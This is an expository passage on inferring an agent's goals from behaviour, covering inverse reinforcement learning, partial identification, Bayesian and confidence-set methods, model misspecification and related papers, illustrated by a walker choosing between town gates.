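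Abbeel and Ng's method is not among the five, and its guarantee does not depend on a posterior. Syed and Schapire's method is among them, but its guarantee comes from the game rather than from the uniform prior. Because the learner can always copy the expert, it does at least as well as the expert for every permitted set of weights, even if the true weights are ones that a Bayesian would have considered very unlikely. Choosing the peak of a posterior does not provide this guarantee in general.

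## Checking which goals the data can tell apart

After 100 mornings at the gates, an observer can be almost certain whether the walker is heading north, to the station, or to the bakery, but still can't tell whether a northbound walker is going to the park or the lake. When the identified set contains more than one goal, as it does here, statisticians call the goal partially identified. With enough data, Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods normally give similar answers about goals the data can tell apart, but their answers about goals it can't tell apart can differ no matter how much data is collected.

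### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest ambiguity is scale. Doubling every reward doubles the total for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. A noisily rational agent's choices do depend on scale, through β times the difference in Q, so an observer who knows β can work out how large the differences are. If β is unknown, the observer can infer only the product. For example, a walker with β ≈ 2.2 who values the right gate 1 more than the wrong one chooses the right gate nine times out of ten, and so does a walker with β ≈ 1.1 who values it 2 more.

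Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It starts with any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and alters the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Because γ discounts later rewards, the loss carries one more factor of γ, so the two cancel. Over a whole path, only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy.

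Suppose γ is 0.9 and the walker gets a reward of 1 for reaching the park, where the walk ends, and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the North gate has a potential of 10 and every other place has a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to North gate | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| North gate to park | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| North gate back home | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

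Walking to the park is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shaped ones. Turning back at the gate is worth 0 under both. Because these values match, no record of walks can distinguish someone who wants to be in the park from someone who loves arriving at the gate and dislikes going on to the park. The observer's list of four goals avoids the problem only because the observer decided, before watching anyone, to put rewards only at destinations.

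Some rewards also stay hidden because no available action reveals them. Suppose a ferry beyond the North gate runs on half of mornings, and the walker has to choose a gate before finding out whether it is running. A walker who gets 2 when it runs and 0 when it doesn't will behave the same as one who gets 1 either way. If a bridge to an island is closed, the reward for reaching the island could have any value without changing the walker's behavior.

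In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call changes like these S′-redistribution. The term covers any change that leaves the expected reward of every action in every state the same. They proved that, for a noisily rational agent with a known β, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and rescaling all preserve how the agent would rank the possible policies. With unlimited data, an observer could therefore rank every policy in that environment as the agent would, even without knowing β.

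An agent that always acts optimally reveals less about its goals than a noisily rational one, which makes mistakes but makes worse ones less often. If a walker always takes the best of three routes, we can't tell which of the other two is better. A noisily rational walker takes the second-best route more often than the worst, so we can rank all three. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour generally doesn't determine the full ranking of policies, though it does determine which policies are optimal if the agent takes each of the actions tied for best some of the time.

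### Using the inferred reward elsewhere

These ambiguities do no harm as long as the inferred reward is used in the environment where the observer learned it. But one of the main reasons to infer a goal is to use it in another environment. Skalse and Abate show that if actions have even slightly different effects there, reward functions that fitted the same behaviour can have different optimal policies. They also show that, whatever the behaviour was, some of these reward functions will be as far apart as their measure of distance allows.

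A small change in how often the ferry runs can change which gate a walker should use. If the ferry runs on half of mornings, a walker who gets 1,000 when it runs and −998 when it doesn't gets 1 on average. If it runs on 49% of mornings, the average falls to about −19, and this walker should avoid the North gate. A walker who gets 1 whether or not the ferry runs should make the same choice as before.

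A change in the discount can cause a similar problem. Suppose a machine learns the shaped rewards in the table but uses a γ of 0.8. Going to the park is now worth 9 − 0.8 × 9 = 1.8. Pacing between home and the gate forever earns 9, then −10, and so on, which is worth about 2.8 after discounting. The machine would therefore earn more by never reaching the park, even though the person it learned from went there every day.

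These are worst cases, and the ferry example depends on extreme rewards. If all rewards had to lie between 0 and 2, the change from 50% to 49% could alter the value of going north by at most 0.02. A prior that favours small rewards has a similar effect, but it makes bad cases improbable rather than impossible. More varied observations can also help. An observer who watched a noisily rational walker under two ferry timetables could work out the rewards for both kinds of morning, since each timetable gives a different average of the two rewards.

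### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy the person follows. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so any remaining ambiguity can't come from a shortage of data.

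Suppose a walker always goes north. At least three very different pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for North | Reward for South |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Goes north whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The walker might be fully rational, perfectly anti-rational, or acting from habit without wanting anything. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Their one-line proof is that, for any policy, some planner produces it whatever the rewards are. Watching the agent in other environments can resolve some of the earlier ambiguities but not this one, because an anti-rational agent with reversed goals behaves like its rational counterpart in every environment.

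This matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a helper must choose a gate for the walker, and one gate is worth 1 and the other −1. Choosing the wrong gate loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever gate is right, and no other strategy does better in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: without assumptions about rationality, any policy the helper adopts risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

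The problem affects Bayesians and non-Bayesians alike, because it undermines the likelihood they share. To compute the probability of a policy given a reward function, one has to average over planners:

P(policy | reward) = Σ P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The sum runs over all planners. The likelihood is undefined without the last factor, so maximum likelihood needs that factor too. Assuming that the walker is noisily rational amounts to giving one planner a probability of 1.

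### Why simplicity doesn't help

In other problems where countless explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. This is Occam's razor, and a Bayesian can apply it with a prior that gives simpler explanations more probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They argue as follows:

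1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and this takes only a short instruction. A compatible pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a short program can construct each of the three pairs in the table. For example, it can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
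4. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner reverse it back takes only a few more instructions. A person's true reward function and its exact opposite therefore belong to pairs of almost equal complexity.

The argument depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the true pair has a one-character program and every other pair has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, one that can express the operations in steps 1, 2 and 4 briefly.

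They also conjecture that any pair that matches human judgements about rationality is much more complex than the three in the table. If so, a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answers. To support this, they point out that a realistic planner would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's biases would have to contain thousands of facts like this. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because step 4 still leaves the observer unable to tell what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

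### Replies to the argument

Stuart Armstrong presented the result in a 2020 talk. Daniel Filan objected that the argument treats anything that affects decisions as a preference, whereas the ordinary notion is richer and implies, for example, that someone who prefers an option is usually more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is needed, but he thought that each added assumption removes a huge number of interpretations without getting close enough to the right one.

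Filan's condition rules out the anti-rational walker, who wants one gate and always takes the other, and the walker who goes north whatever the rewards are. It still allows the fully rational walker, who always does exactly what they want. Applied to people, that explanation would treat every missed train and lost bet as intended, so observers need some further assumption to recognise a mistake.

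Another reply is that simplicity was only one of many plausible constraints, so its failure doesn't show that the problem is hard. People know a lot about each other before they see any behaviour, for example that nearly everyone wants to avoid pain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such knowledge is enough in everyday life. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they disagree with the critics about how many are necessary. Armstrong hopes that a small number would let a machine use the psychological literature, which is full of statements about which behaviours are biases.

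There may also be no true pair to find, because people may not have reward functions in their heads. This would not affect predictions, since every compatible pair gives the same forecast of the walker's next gate. But a helper still has to decide which outcomes would be good for the walker.

The argument shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to identify an agent's goals, but it leaves open whether adding a few modest assumptions about people would be. A Bayesian can put such an assumption in the prior, for example by making anti-rationality a thousand times less probable than rationality. No amount of behaviour will change those odds if both explain it equally well. A confidence set has no prior odds and would contain every reward function if every planner were allowed, so a non-Bayesian has to rule out some planners completely before starting.

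### Park and lake after 100 mornings

The same difference appears in the walker example, where the behavioural model is known. The gates can't separate the park from the lake, so the informed observer, whose priors are 0.576 for the park and 0.024 for the lake, will always give the park 96% of their combined probability.

The observer builds the walker's confidence set by testing each goal. For each one, they add up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable under that goal than the one observed, and reject the goal if the total is below 5%. A walker who wants the station goes north twice in three mornings with probability 2.7% and three times with probability 0.1%. The total is 2.8%, so the observer rejects the station. The total is 27.1% for the park and the lake and 100% for the bakery, so these three stay in the set.

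Suppose the observer watches for 100 mornings and the walker goes north on 90 of them. The bakery and the station are no longer credible. The park has a posterior probability of 0.96, so the 95% credible set contains only the park. The confidence set still contains both the park and the lake, because the test always gives the same result for both.

If the walker is going to the lake, the credible set almost always excludes the lake, and observing more mornings won't help. The Bayesian guarantee still holds, because it only requires the sets to be right on average over the prior. If the goals in a population matched the prior, sets built this way after 100 mornings would contain the true goal for about 97.6% of walkers, with nearly all the failures among those going to the lake. If half of the northbound walkers were actually going to the lake, the figure would fall to about 70%, and observations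 of the gates alone could not reveal the drop.

If the observer had only wanted to know whether the walker was going north, both sets would have contained the same single answer. This is normal in large samples when the question can be answered from the data.

### Moon and Schorfheide's theorem

Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derived the general form of this disagreement. They distinguish φ, which the data can reveal, from θ, which the observer wants to know. For the walker, φ is the probability of going north and θ is the destination. The values of θ compatible with a given φ form its identified set. More data makes the estimate of φ more accurate but never changes the probabilities of different θ for a given φ, which come from the prior. Moon and Schorfheide trace this point back to Kadane (1974).

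Suppose behaviour shows that a person values something at between φ and φ + 1, and each observation measures φ with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 observations, the estimate of φ is 3, so the estimated identified set runs from 3 to 4. A Bayesian who thinks all values in this range are equally likely can cut 5% from each end, which gives a 90% credible set from 3.05 to 3.95. The corresponding confidence set runs from about 2.99 to 4.01.

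The confidence set has to be larger than the estimated identified set because its guarantee must hold even if θ is at the edge of the identified set. If φ and θ are both 3, the estimate of φ will be above 3 about half the time, and the estimated identified set will then miss θ. Coverage would be only about 50%, so a higher guarantee requires some margin on both sides. This margin shrinks to zero with more data, but the Bayesian credible set still leaves out 5% at each end. If θ is in one of those end pieces, the credible set will eventually miss it every time, just as it missed the lake.

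Moon and Schorfheide proved that, under regularity conditions, credible sets can lie strictly inside the estimated identified set in large samples, while valid confidence sets extend beyond it. The walker's confidence set equals the identified set only because there are so few possible goals. One exception to the theorem is that if the observer infers θ together with the hidden quantity that links it to φ, the smallest credible set of the kind Moon and Schorfheide study is also a valid confidence set.

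They illustrate the Bayesian half of the theorem with a game between two firms, each deciding whether to enter a market. An economist sees who enters and wants to infer how profitable each firm would be alone and in competition. In some markets, either firm could make a profit alone but neither could if both entered. These markets have two stable outcomes, one with each firm as the monopolist, and the model doesn't determine which will occur. In their simulation, neither firm enters 7% of markets, the first firm enters alone in 48%, the second enters alone in 33%, and both enter in 12%. Only three of these frequencies are independent, because the four add up to 100%. From them the economist has to infer five unknowns, which are four profit parameters and the probability that the first firm becomes the monopolist when either could.

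Moon and Schorfheide tried three priors for this last probability, centred on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, when the true value was 0.7. With 50 markets, the choice of prior made almost no difference to the estimated frequencies. It affected the inferred profits somewhat, but less than uncertainty about the frequencies did. With 1,000 markets, the posterior was concentrated near the identified set. The remaining uncertainty was mainly about which point in that set was correct, and the prior determines how probable each point is.

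### The prior as information

Bayesians reply that ignoring the prior would waste information. If 96% of northbound walkers go to the park, someone who wants to meet this walker should wait there. The confidence set gives no reason to prefer the park to the lake. A minimax decision maker who knows only that the walker is going north would toss a coin to choose between them, and would miss half of the walkers. Moon and Schorfheide note that a Bayesian can make such a decision without a set, by choosing the option with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

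This reply is strong when the 96% comes from following earlier walkers through the gate. It is much weaker when the number is a guess or a program's default setting, because the final answer looks just as precise. Moon and Schorfheide warn that a prior that looks vague for one set of quantities can be highly informative about the identified set after a nonlinear transformation. They recommend showing how the answer changes with the prior, even when the sample is large.

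### A posterior for the identified set

As a compromise, several economists have proposed using Bayes' rule for what the data can reveal and leaving the rest open. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian Inference in a Class of Partially Identified Models*, compute posterior probabilities for statements about the identified set instead of the true goal. After North, North, South, the informed observer assigns probability 0.762 to the set containing the park and the lake, 0.196 to the set containing only the bakery, and 0.042 to the set containing only the station. The observer needs priors for the three kinds of behaviour, but not for how northbound walkers divide between the park and the lake.

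When the goal is a list of numbers, the identified set can have a complicated shape. In *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Smooth Convex Models*, Liao and Simoni (2019) describe a convex identified set by how far it extends in each direction, then compute a posterior for those distances.

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) use a single prior for what the data can reveal and allow every possible prior for the rest. In the walker example, this means keeping the prior probability of 0.6 for going north but allowing any division of it between the park and the lake. After three mornings, the posterior probability of the park could be anything from 0 to 0.762, depending on the division. A robust 95% credible set must contain at least 95% of the posterior probability under all these priors.

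| Method | After North, North, South | After 100 mornings, 90 of them North |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credible set | Park, bakery, station | Park |
| Confidence set | Park, lake, bakery | Park, lake |
| Robust credible set | Park, lake, bakery | Park, lake |

The robust set matches the confidence set in both columns. After three mornings, the match is partly luck, because it depends on the priors for north, the station and the bakery. In large samples, the two sets typically agree under suitable conditions. Moon and Schorfheide describe a simple way to achieve this, which is to start with a set for φ that is valid by both standards and then include every θ compatible with any φ in that set.

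The resulting set contains the goals that fit the observed behaviour, much like the PAC estimates of the identified set for reward functions. It doesn't help an observer choose between the park and the lake, which still requires a prior, a worst-case rule, or data on where the agent goes after the gate.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Sometimes the observer mainly wants to know what an agent will do next, for example when deciding whether an AI system is safe to use in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a case in which the observer can see how well the agent is doing but doesn't know what it believes about the world. They make three main assumptions. The agent acts as if it has a model of cause and effect that correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment. It always takes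 the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer's records include the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every available decision.

Their first theorem covers changes that fix some feature of the environment at a known value. For each decision, the records put upper and lower bounds on how well the agent could expect it to turn out after the change. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its upper bound is below the lower bound of some other decision. If the two ranges overlap, the agent could favour either decision while holding beliefs that fit all the records.

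In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have a particular blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of these, and treatment 0 works for only one. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds of patient would respond at this blood pressure.

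| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if it fails for the other three kinds | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Success rate if it works for the other three kinds | 0.8 | 1.0 |

At worst, treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's minus treatment 1's is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one does better even in its worst case. Both differences are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though treatment 1 worked twice as often for patients with this blood pressure. In the example, treatment 1 would actually succeed for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. But the AI could believe that treatment 1 succeeds for 40% of them and treatment 0 for 80% without contradicting anything it has seen.

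The bounds depend heavily on how common the new condition was in the records. If the success rates for patients with this blood pressure stayed the same but more than two thirds of patients had it, treatment 1 would beat treatment 0 even in the worst case. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. The table gives lower bounds on how much better the AI might judge each treatment to be than the other.

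| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's beliefs about the original environment are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Share with this blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%, cause unknown | −0.55 | −1 |
| Nature of the change completely unknown | −1 | −1 |

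The result in the last row is general. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, they cannot rule out any decision from any record of behaviour. The bounds for the proxy and for the rise to 90% are not always the tightest possible, so they may overstate the uncertainty. Without a known relation between the AI's real objective and the utility in the records, the bounds would again be −1.

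A Bayesian could put a prior over the AI's possible beliefs and calculate a single probability that it will choose treatment 1. But all the beliefs that remain possible fit the records equally well, so their relative odds would come from the prior, as they do for the park and the lake. Bellot and colleagues show that records from more environments can narrow the bounds without a prior. In the medical example, a trial of both treatments on patients taking the second drug would show how the other three kinds of patient respond.

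## Checking the assumptions about how the agent chooses

Suppose a walker wants to go to the station, which is beyond the South gate, but the path from that gate is icy. The walker knows about the ice and takes the long way round through the North gate nine mornings in ten. Over ten mornings, an observer who doesn't know about the ice sees the walker use the North gate nine times and the South gate once.

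The observer still assumes that someone going to the station uses the South gate with probability 0.9, so each use of the North gate multiplies the odds of the park over the station by nine, and each use of the South gate divides them by nine. Together, the ten mornings multiply the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million. The informed observer, who initially thought the park twice as probable as the station, now gives the station about one chance in 86 million.

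A confidence set leads to the same mistake. Under the observer's assumptions, someone walking to the station would go north on nine or more of ten mornings with a probability of about nine in a billion, so the observer rejects the station. The observer also rejects the bakery and keeps the park and the lake. The procedure is supposed to include the true goal at least 95% of the time, but for this walker it includes the station about once in 110,000 repetitions.

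This is a case of misspecification, in which no goal in the model, combined with its behavioural model, describes the agent correctly. The model in the park example gives the right probabilities for the gates but misidentifies what the walker wants. It predicts that the walker will choose North on nine mornings in ten, which matches the data exactly, so no check on these data can reveal the error. More mornings with the same icy gate would only make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

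Someone who knew about the ice would draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose the right gate is normally worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the ice lowers the value of the South gate by 2. A station walker then prefers North by 1 and takes it with probability 0.9. A park walker prefers North by 3 and takes it with probability 0.9986. The single South choice is now strong evidence for the station, and the whole record is about 29 times as likely for a station walker as for a park walker.

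The assumed error rate determines how confident the observer becomes. If the observer thought that walkers chose the right gate with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, each North would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The ten mornings would multiply them by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and the station would still have a probability of 1.8%. Estimating the error rate from the record wouldn't prevent overconfidence, because nine Norths in ten mornings suggest a very reliable park walker.

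### Where unlimited data leads

The general result behind this example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a goal predicts the agent's actions:

D(goal) = Σ P(action) × log [P(action) / P(action | goal)]

The sum runs over the actions, and P(action) is the true probability of each. As the number of independent choices n grows, the log likelihood ratio of two goals, divided by n, approaches the difference between their divergences. For the icy walker, with natural logarithms, D is 0 for the park, 0.37 for the bakery and 1.76 for the station. Each morning's choice therefore multiplies the odds of the park over the station by exp(1.76), or about 5.8, on average.

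The prior changes the odds between goals by a fixed factor, which the data eventually outweigh unless the prior is zero. Maximum likelihood and the posterior therefore both converge on the goal whose predictions have the smallest divergence from the agent's behavior, at least when the list of goals is finite and no other goal ties for the smallest divergence. Infinite sets of goals need extra technical conditions. The goal that predicts the actions best in this sense may not be the agent's actual goal.

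In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains how a wrong model affects inferences about hidden quantities such as goals. Machine learning is good at predicting things that appear in the data. If the model is correct, training it to predict well also recovers the hidden quantities, under some technical conditions. If the model is wrong, training can fail to recover them even with plenty of data. This differs from overfitting, which more data would cure. His simplest example is a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and no line fits well everywhere.

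He also considers an economist who infers how much people like various drinks from their purchases, without knowing the temperature on each day. People want cold drinks on warm days. The model might link this preference to some recorded characteristic of the buyers that happens to go with warm weather. Its estimates of everyone's tastes might instead become less certain, or it might understate the differences in value between drinks, so that noise accounts for the switching. Any of these models could predict purchases well even if the variable labeled "utility" isn't the buyers' actual utility.

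One reader of the essay replied that a capable AI would not stay with a bad model. Like a scientist, it would try others until one appeared to be correct. This is a good answer for the straight line, where the errors show a pattern. It is less helpful for the icy walker, because the park model already appears to be correct, so the AI has no reason to look further.

### Beliefs, short records and long plans

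In a 2018 essay, Steinhardt and Evans list ways in which inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can lead to wrong conclusions about an agent. One arises when the observer and the agent have different information. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting a password might appear to enjoy resetting it. In both cases, the observer mistakes the result of an action for its purpose.

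Observers can also be wrong about what counts as a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may be weak evidence of the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in videos has to treat the blow as either a choice or a reflex, and an IRL method that uses those labels relies on the same assumption. The method can't correct the assumption from the video, because the video doesn't show what went on in the pilot's mind.

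Steinhardt and Evans worked through a numerical example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a small penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational agent would either do the work on the first day or never do it, but Alice waits until the last day.

One Bayesian observer assumes that Alice is noisily rational, with an unknown level of noise. After she puts off the work for six days, this observer is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does the work, the observer's estimate of R returns almost to where it began, because the model can explain the whole record only as very noisy behaviour. A second Bayesian observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, which leads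 people to put off the same task repeatedly. This observer never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. The more detailed model prevents a bad conclusion, but only if someone suspects procrastination beforehand.

Another problem is that companies often have brief snapshots of many people rather than long histories of a few. Two people doing different things might have different goals, or they might be at different stages of the same plan. Similarly, if a politician's support rises by two points between polls of different people, two in a hundred may have switched to her, or six may have switched to her and four away. Long histories can also have gaps. For example, a website might record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam they were studying for.

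Long plans are difficult to infer even from a complete record. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys the task predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but small mistakes elsewhere in the model could bring its accuracy below 99%.

Scoring the models by the probabilities they assign, as likelihood methods do, can still favor the wrong goal. Suppose the model with the wrong goal gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day. Its error on day 100 reduces its likelihood by a factor of 100, but this happens only once. A model with the correct goal that gives each day's action a probability of 0.9, perhaps to allow for days off, makes the record about 139 times less likely than the wrong model does. It would need to average about 0.946 to match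 the wrong model's likelihood. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the goal, such as the one for day 100.

The wrong model would also predict that this person will keep doing the boring task after a shortcut to the goal appears. Steinhardt therefore proposes judging hidden quantities by how well they predict behaviour in many different situations, including ones that have not happened. In the example of the walker and the ice, these situations would include mornings after a thaw. He admits it is unclear how to train a model on situations nobody has observed.

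Even that standard may be too weak for inferring what is good for someone. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour in many situations, but a person who knows about addiction might still conclude that he doesn't value it. Steinhardt and Evans mention relying on choices that people make after careful reflection, but leave open how to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

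### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Not every wrong assumption leads to a wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless for three common behavioural models. In their framework, an agent with true reward function R* behaves according to a rule g, while the observer assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function R that satisfies

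f(R) = g(R*)

The observer's model is robust to the error if every such R is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate count two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stronger standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

The third behavioural model they compare is maximum causal entropy, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable.

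| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None |
| Noisily rational agent | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong weight on the bonus |

The noisily rational model is therefore much safer than assuming an optimal agent. Even if someone's errors follow a pattern quite unlike the softmax formula, the observer can still learn which policies are best for them. But to learn how they would rank the other policies, the observer needs the correct formula, except for the value of β.

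This result seems to conflict with the walker example, where the assumed error rate mattered a lot. This is partly because Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so they don't consider how confident an observer should be after ten mornings. Their theorem also requires some reward function in the model to reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. Suppose a park walker goes north only 60% of the time, and the observer assumes 90%. If any reward is allowed, the observer will infer a mild preference for north, which gives the right optimal policy. If the observer considers only the four listed goals, the data will fit a bakery walker, who would go north 50% of the time, better than a park walker, who is assumed to go north 90% of the time. More mornings will then make the observer certain that the goal is the bakery.

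Under any of the three models, an observer who is wrong about what actions lead to, or about how much the agent discounts later rewards, may infer a reward function with different optimal policies from the true one. The ice example involves a mistake of this kind. Errors in the discount are easy to make because researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 per day gives up a reward today for another in ten days. The later reward must be worth at least 1.7 times as much to them, but an observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that it is worth at least 2.9 times as much.

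Skalse and Abate point out that their standards require exact equivalence. If the observer's discount is slightly wrong, the inferred policies will presumably be only slightly wrong too, but Skalse and Abate did not analyse the size of the error. Knowing more about the reward can also remove the problem. For example, if only one transition between states has any reward, the discount no longer affects which policies are best.

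### Relaxing the noise assumption

In the economists' standard model, the hidden payoffs follow a single Gumbel distribution. Norets and Shimizu replace it with a weighted mixture of Gumbel distributions with different centres and widths. The program infers the number of distributions in the mixture along with the model's other unknowns. Such mixtures can approximate a very wide range of distributions while keeping the calculations manageable.

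One study tested the method on simulated records of 100 people over eight periods of illness. In each period, a sick person decides whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The hidden payoffs came from a mixture of two Gumbel distributions, so the standard model was wrong. The goal was to estimate how many times people would see a doctor on average, both at current prices and if visits were free.

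| Average number of visits | True value | Standard model, with 95% confidence interval | Mixture model, with 95% credible interval | 95% credible interval for the identified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices | 1.49 | 1.35 (1.15 to 1.55) | 1.37 (1.17 to 1.58) | 0.99 to 1.84 |
| Free visits | 2.31 | 1.70 (1.46 to 1.94) | 1.72 (1.28 to 2.18) | 1.10 to 3.99 |

The standard model did well at current prices but erred when the researchers asked about a change that was not in the data, as one would expect from Steinhardt's argument. The mixture model's estimate for free visits was 1.72, hardly better than the standard model's 1.70, but its uncertainty was more realistic. Its ordinary credible interval still just missed the true value. The interval for the identified set included the true value but was six times as wide as the standard model's interval. These figures come from one simulated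 dataset, so they show that the standard model can mislead, but not how often it does.

Norets and Shimizu also applied the method to Rust's model of bus engine replacement, again with generated data. They gave the program the exact choice probabilities at 90 levels of mileage, treated as if they came from 3 or 10 observations at each level. The posterior concentrated on the identified set as the number of observations grew. It could take 182 Gumbel distributions to reproduce arbitrary choice probabilities exactly in this model, but a few were enough for a good approximation.

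The mixture relaxes only the assumption about the shape of the hidden payoffs' distribution. The payoffs must still be independent from one period to the next and unrelated to anything else in the model. Ice that stays on the path for weeks violates independence between periods, so a more flexible distribution would not have prevented the observer's error about the walker.

### Learning more slowly and checking predictions

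A simpler precaution is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal)^η × P(goal)

With η = 0.2, the icy walker's ten mornings count as two, multiplying the odds of the park over the station by about 34 instead of 43 million. This is sensible if the choices are less independent than the model assumes. If one patch of ice explains nine detours, for example, they are closer to one piece of evidence than nine. Generalised posteriors go further and replace the likelihood with exp(−η × loss), where the loss can be any measure of how badly a goal fits the actions. An observer could then cap the loss from each action so that a single inexplicable act can't rule out a goal.

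Tempering delays the mistake without preventing it. After 100 mornings with 90 Norths, even the observer with η = 0.2 has multiplied the odds by 9¹⁶, or nearly two million billion. Choosing η is also difficult, because the right value depends on how wrong the model is, and a record that the wrong goal fits perfectly gives no information about that.

In a predictive check, the observer uses the fitted model to simulate new records and looks for features of the real record that rarely appear in them. Suppose the ice forms halfway through, and the station walker goes south for five mornings and then north for five. The bakery hypothesis fits these totals perfectly, but a bakery walker picks a gate afresh each day and would switch gates between 4 and 5 times in ten mornings on average. The probability of switching at most once is 2%, so the order of the mornings shows that something is missing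 from the model.

Checks are more powerful when conditions change. Suppose the original observer, after nine Norths and one South, watches for three more mornings after a thaw and sees South every time. Under the park model, the probability of this is one in a thousand, which should make the observer doubt that model. If the observer only applied Bayes' rule, the odds of the park over the station would still be about 59,000 times what they were before the first morning, because three Souths cancel only three of the earlier factors of nine. The posterior only compares explanations already on the observer's list, while a failed check is a reason to reconsider the list, though someone still has to think of the ice.

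### When the agent is teaching

Demonstrators often know that someone is learning from them, and may act differently as a result. Someone teaching a beginner to cook chicken might wash their hands with exaggerated care. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in three steps. An agent that is simply doing a task follows the noisily rational model. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function R from the path j that the agent takes. A teacher then chooses a path according to how well it would inform that observer:

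P(teacher takes j | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | j)^α

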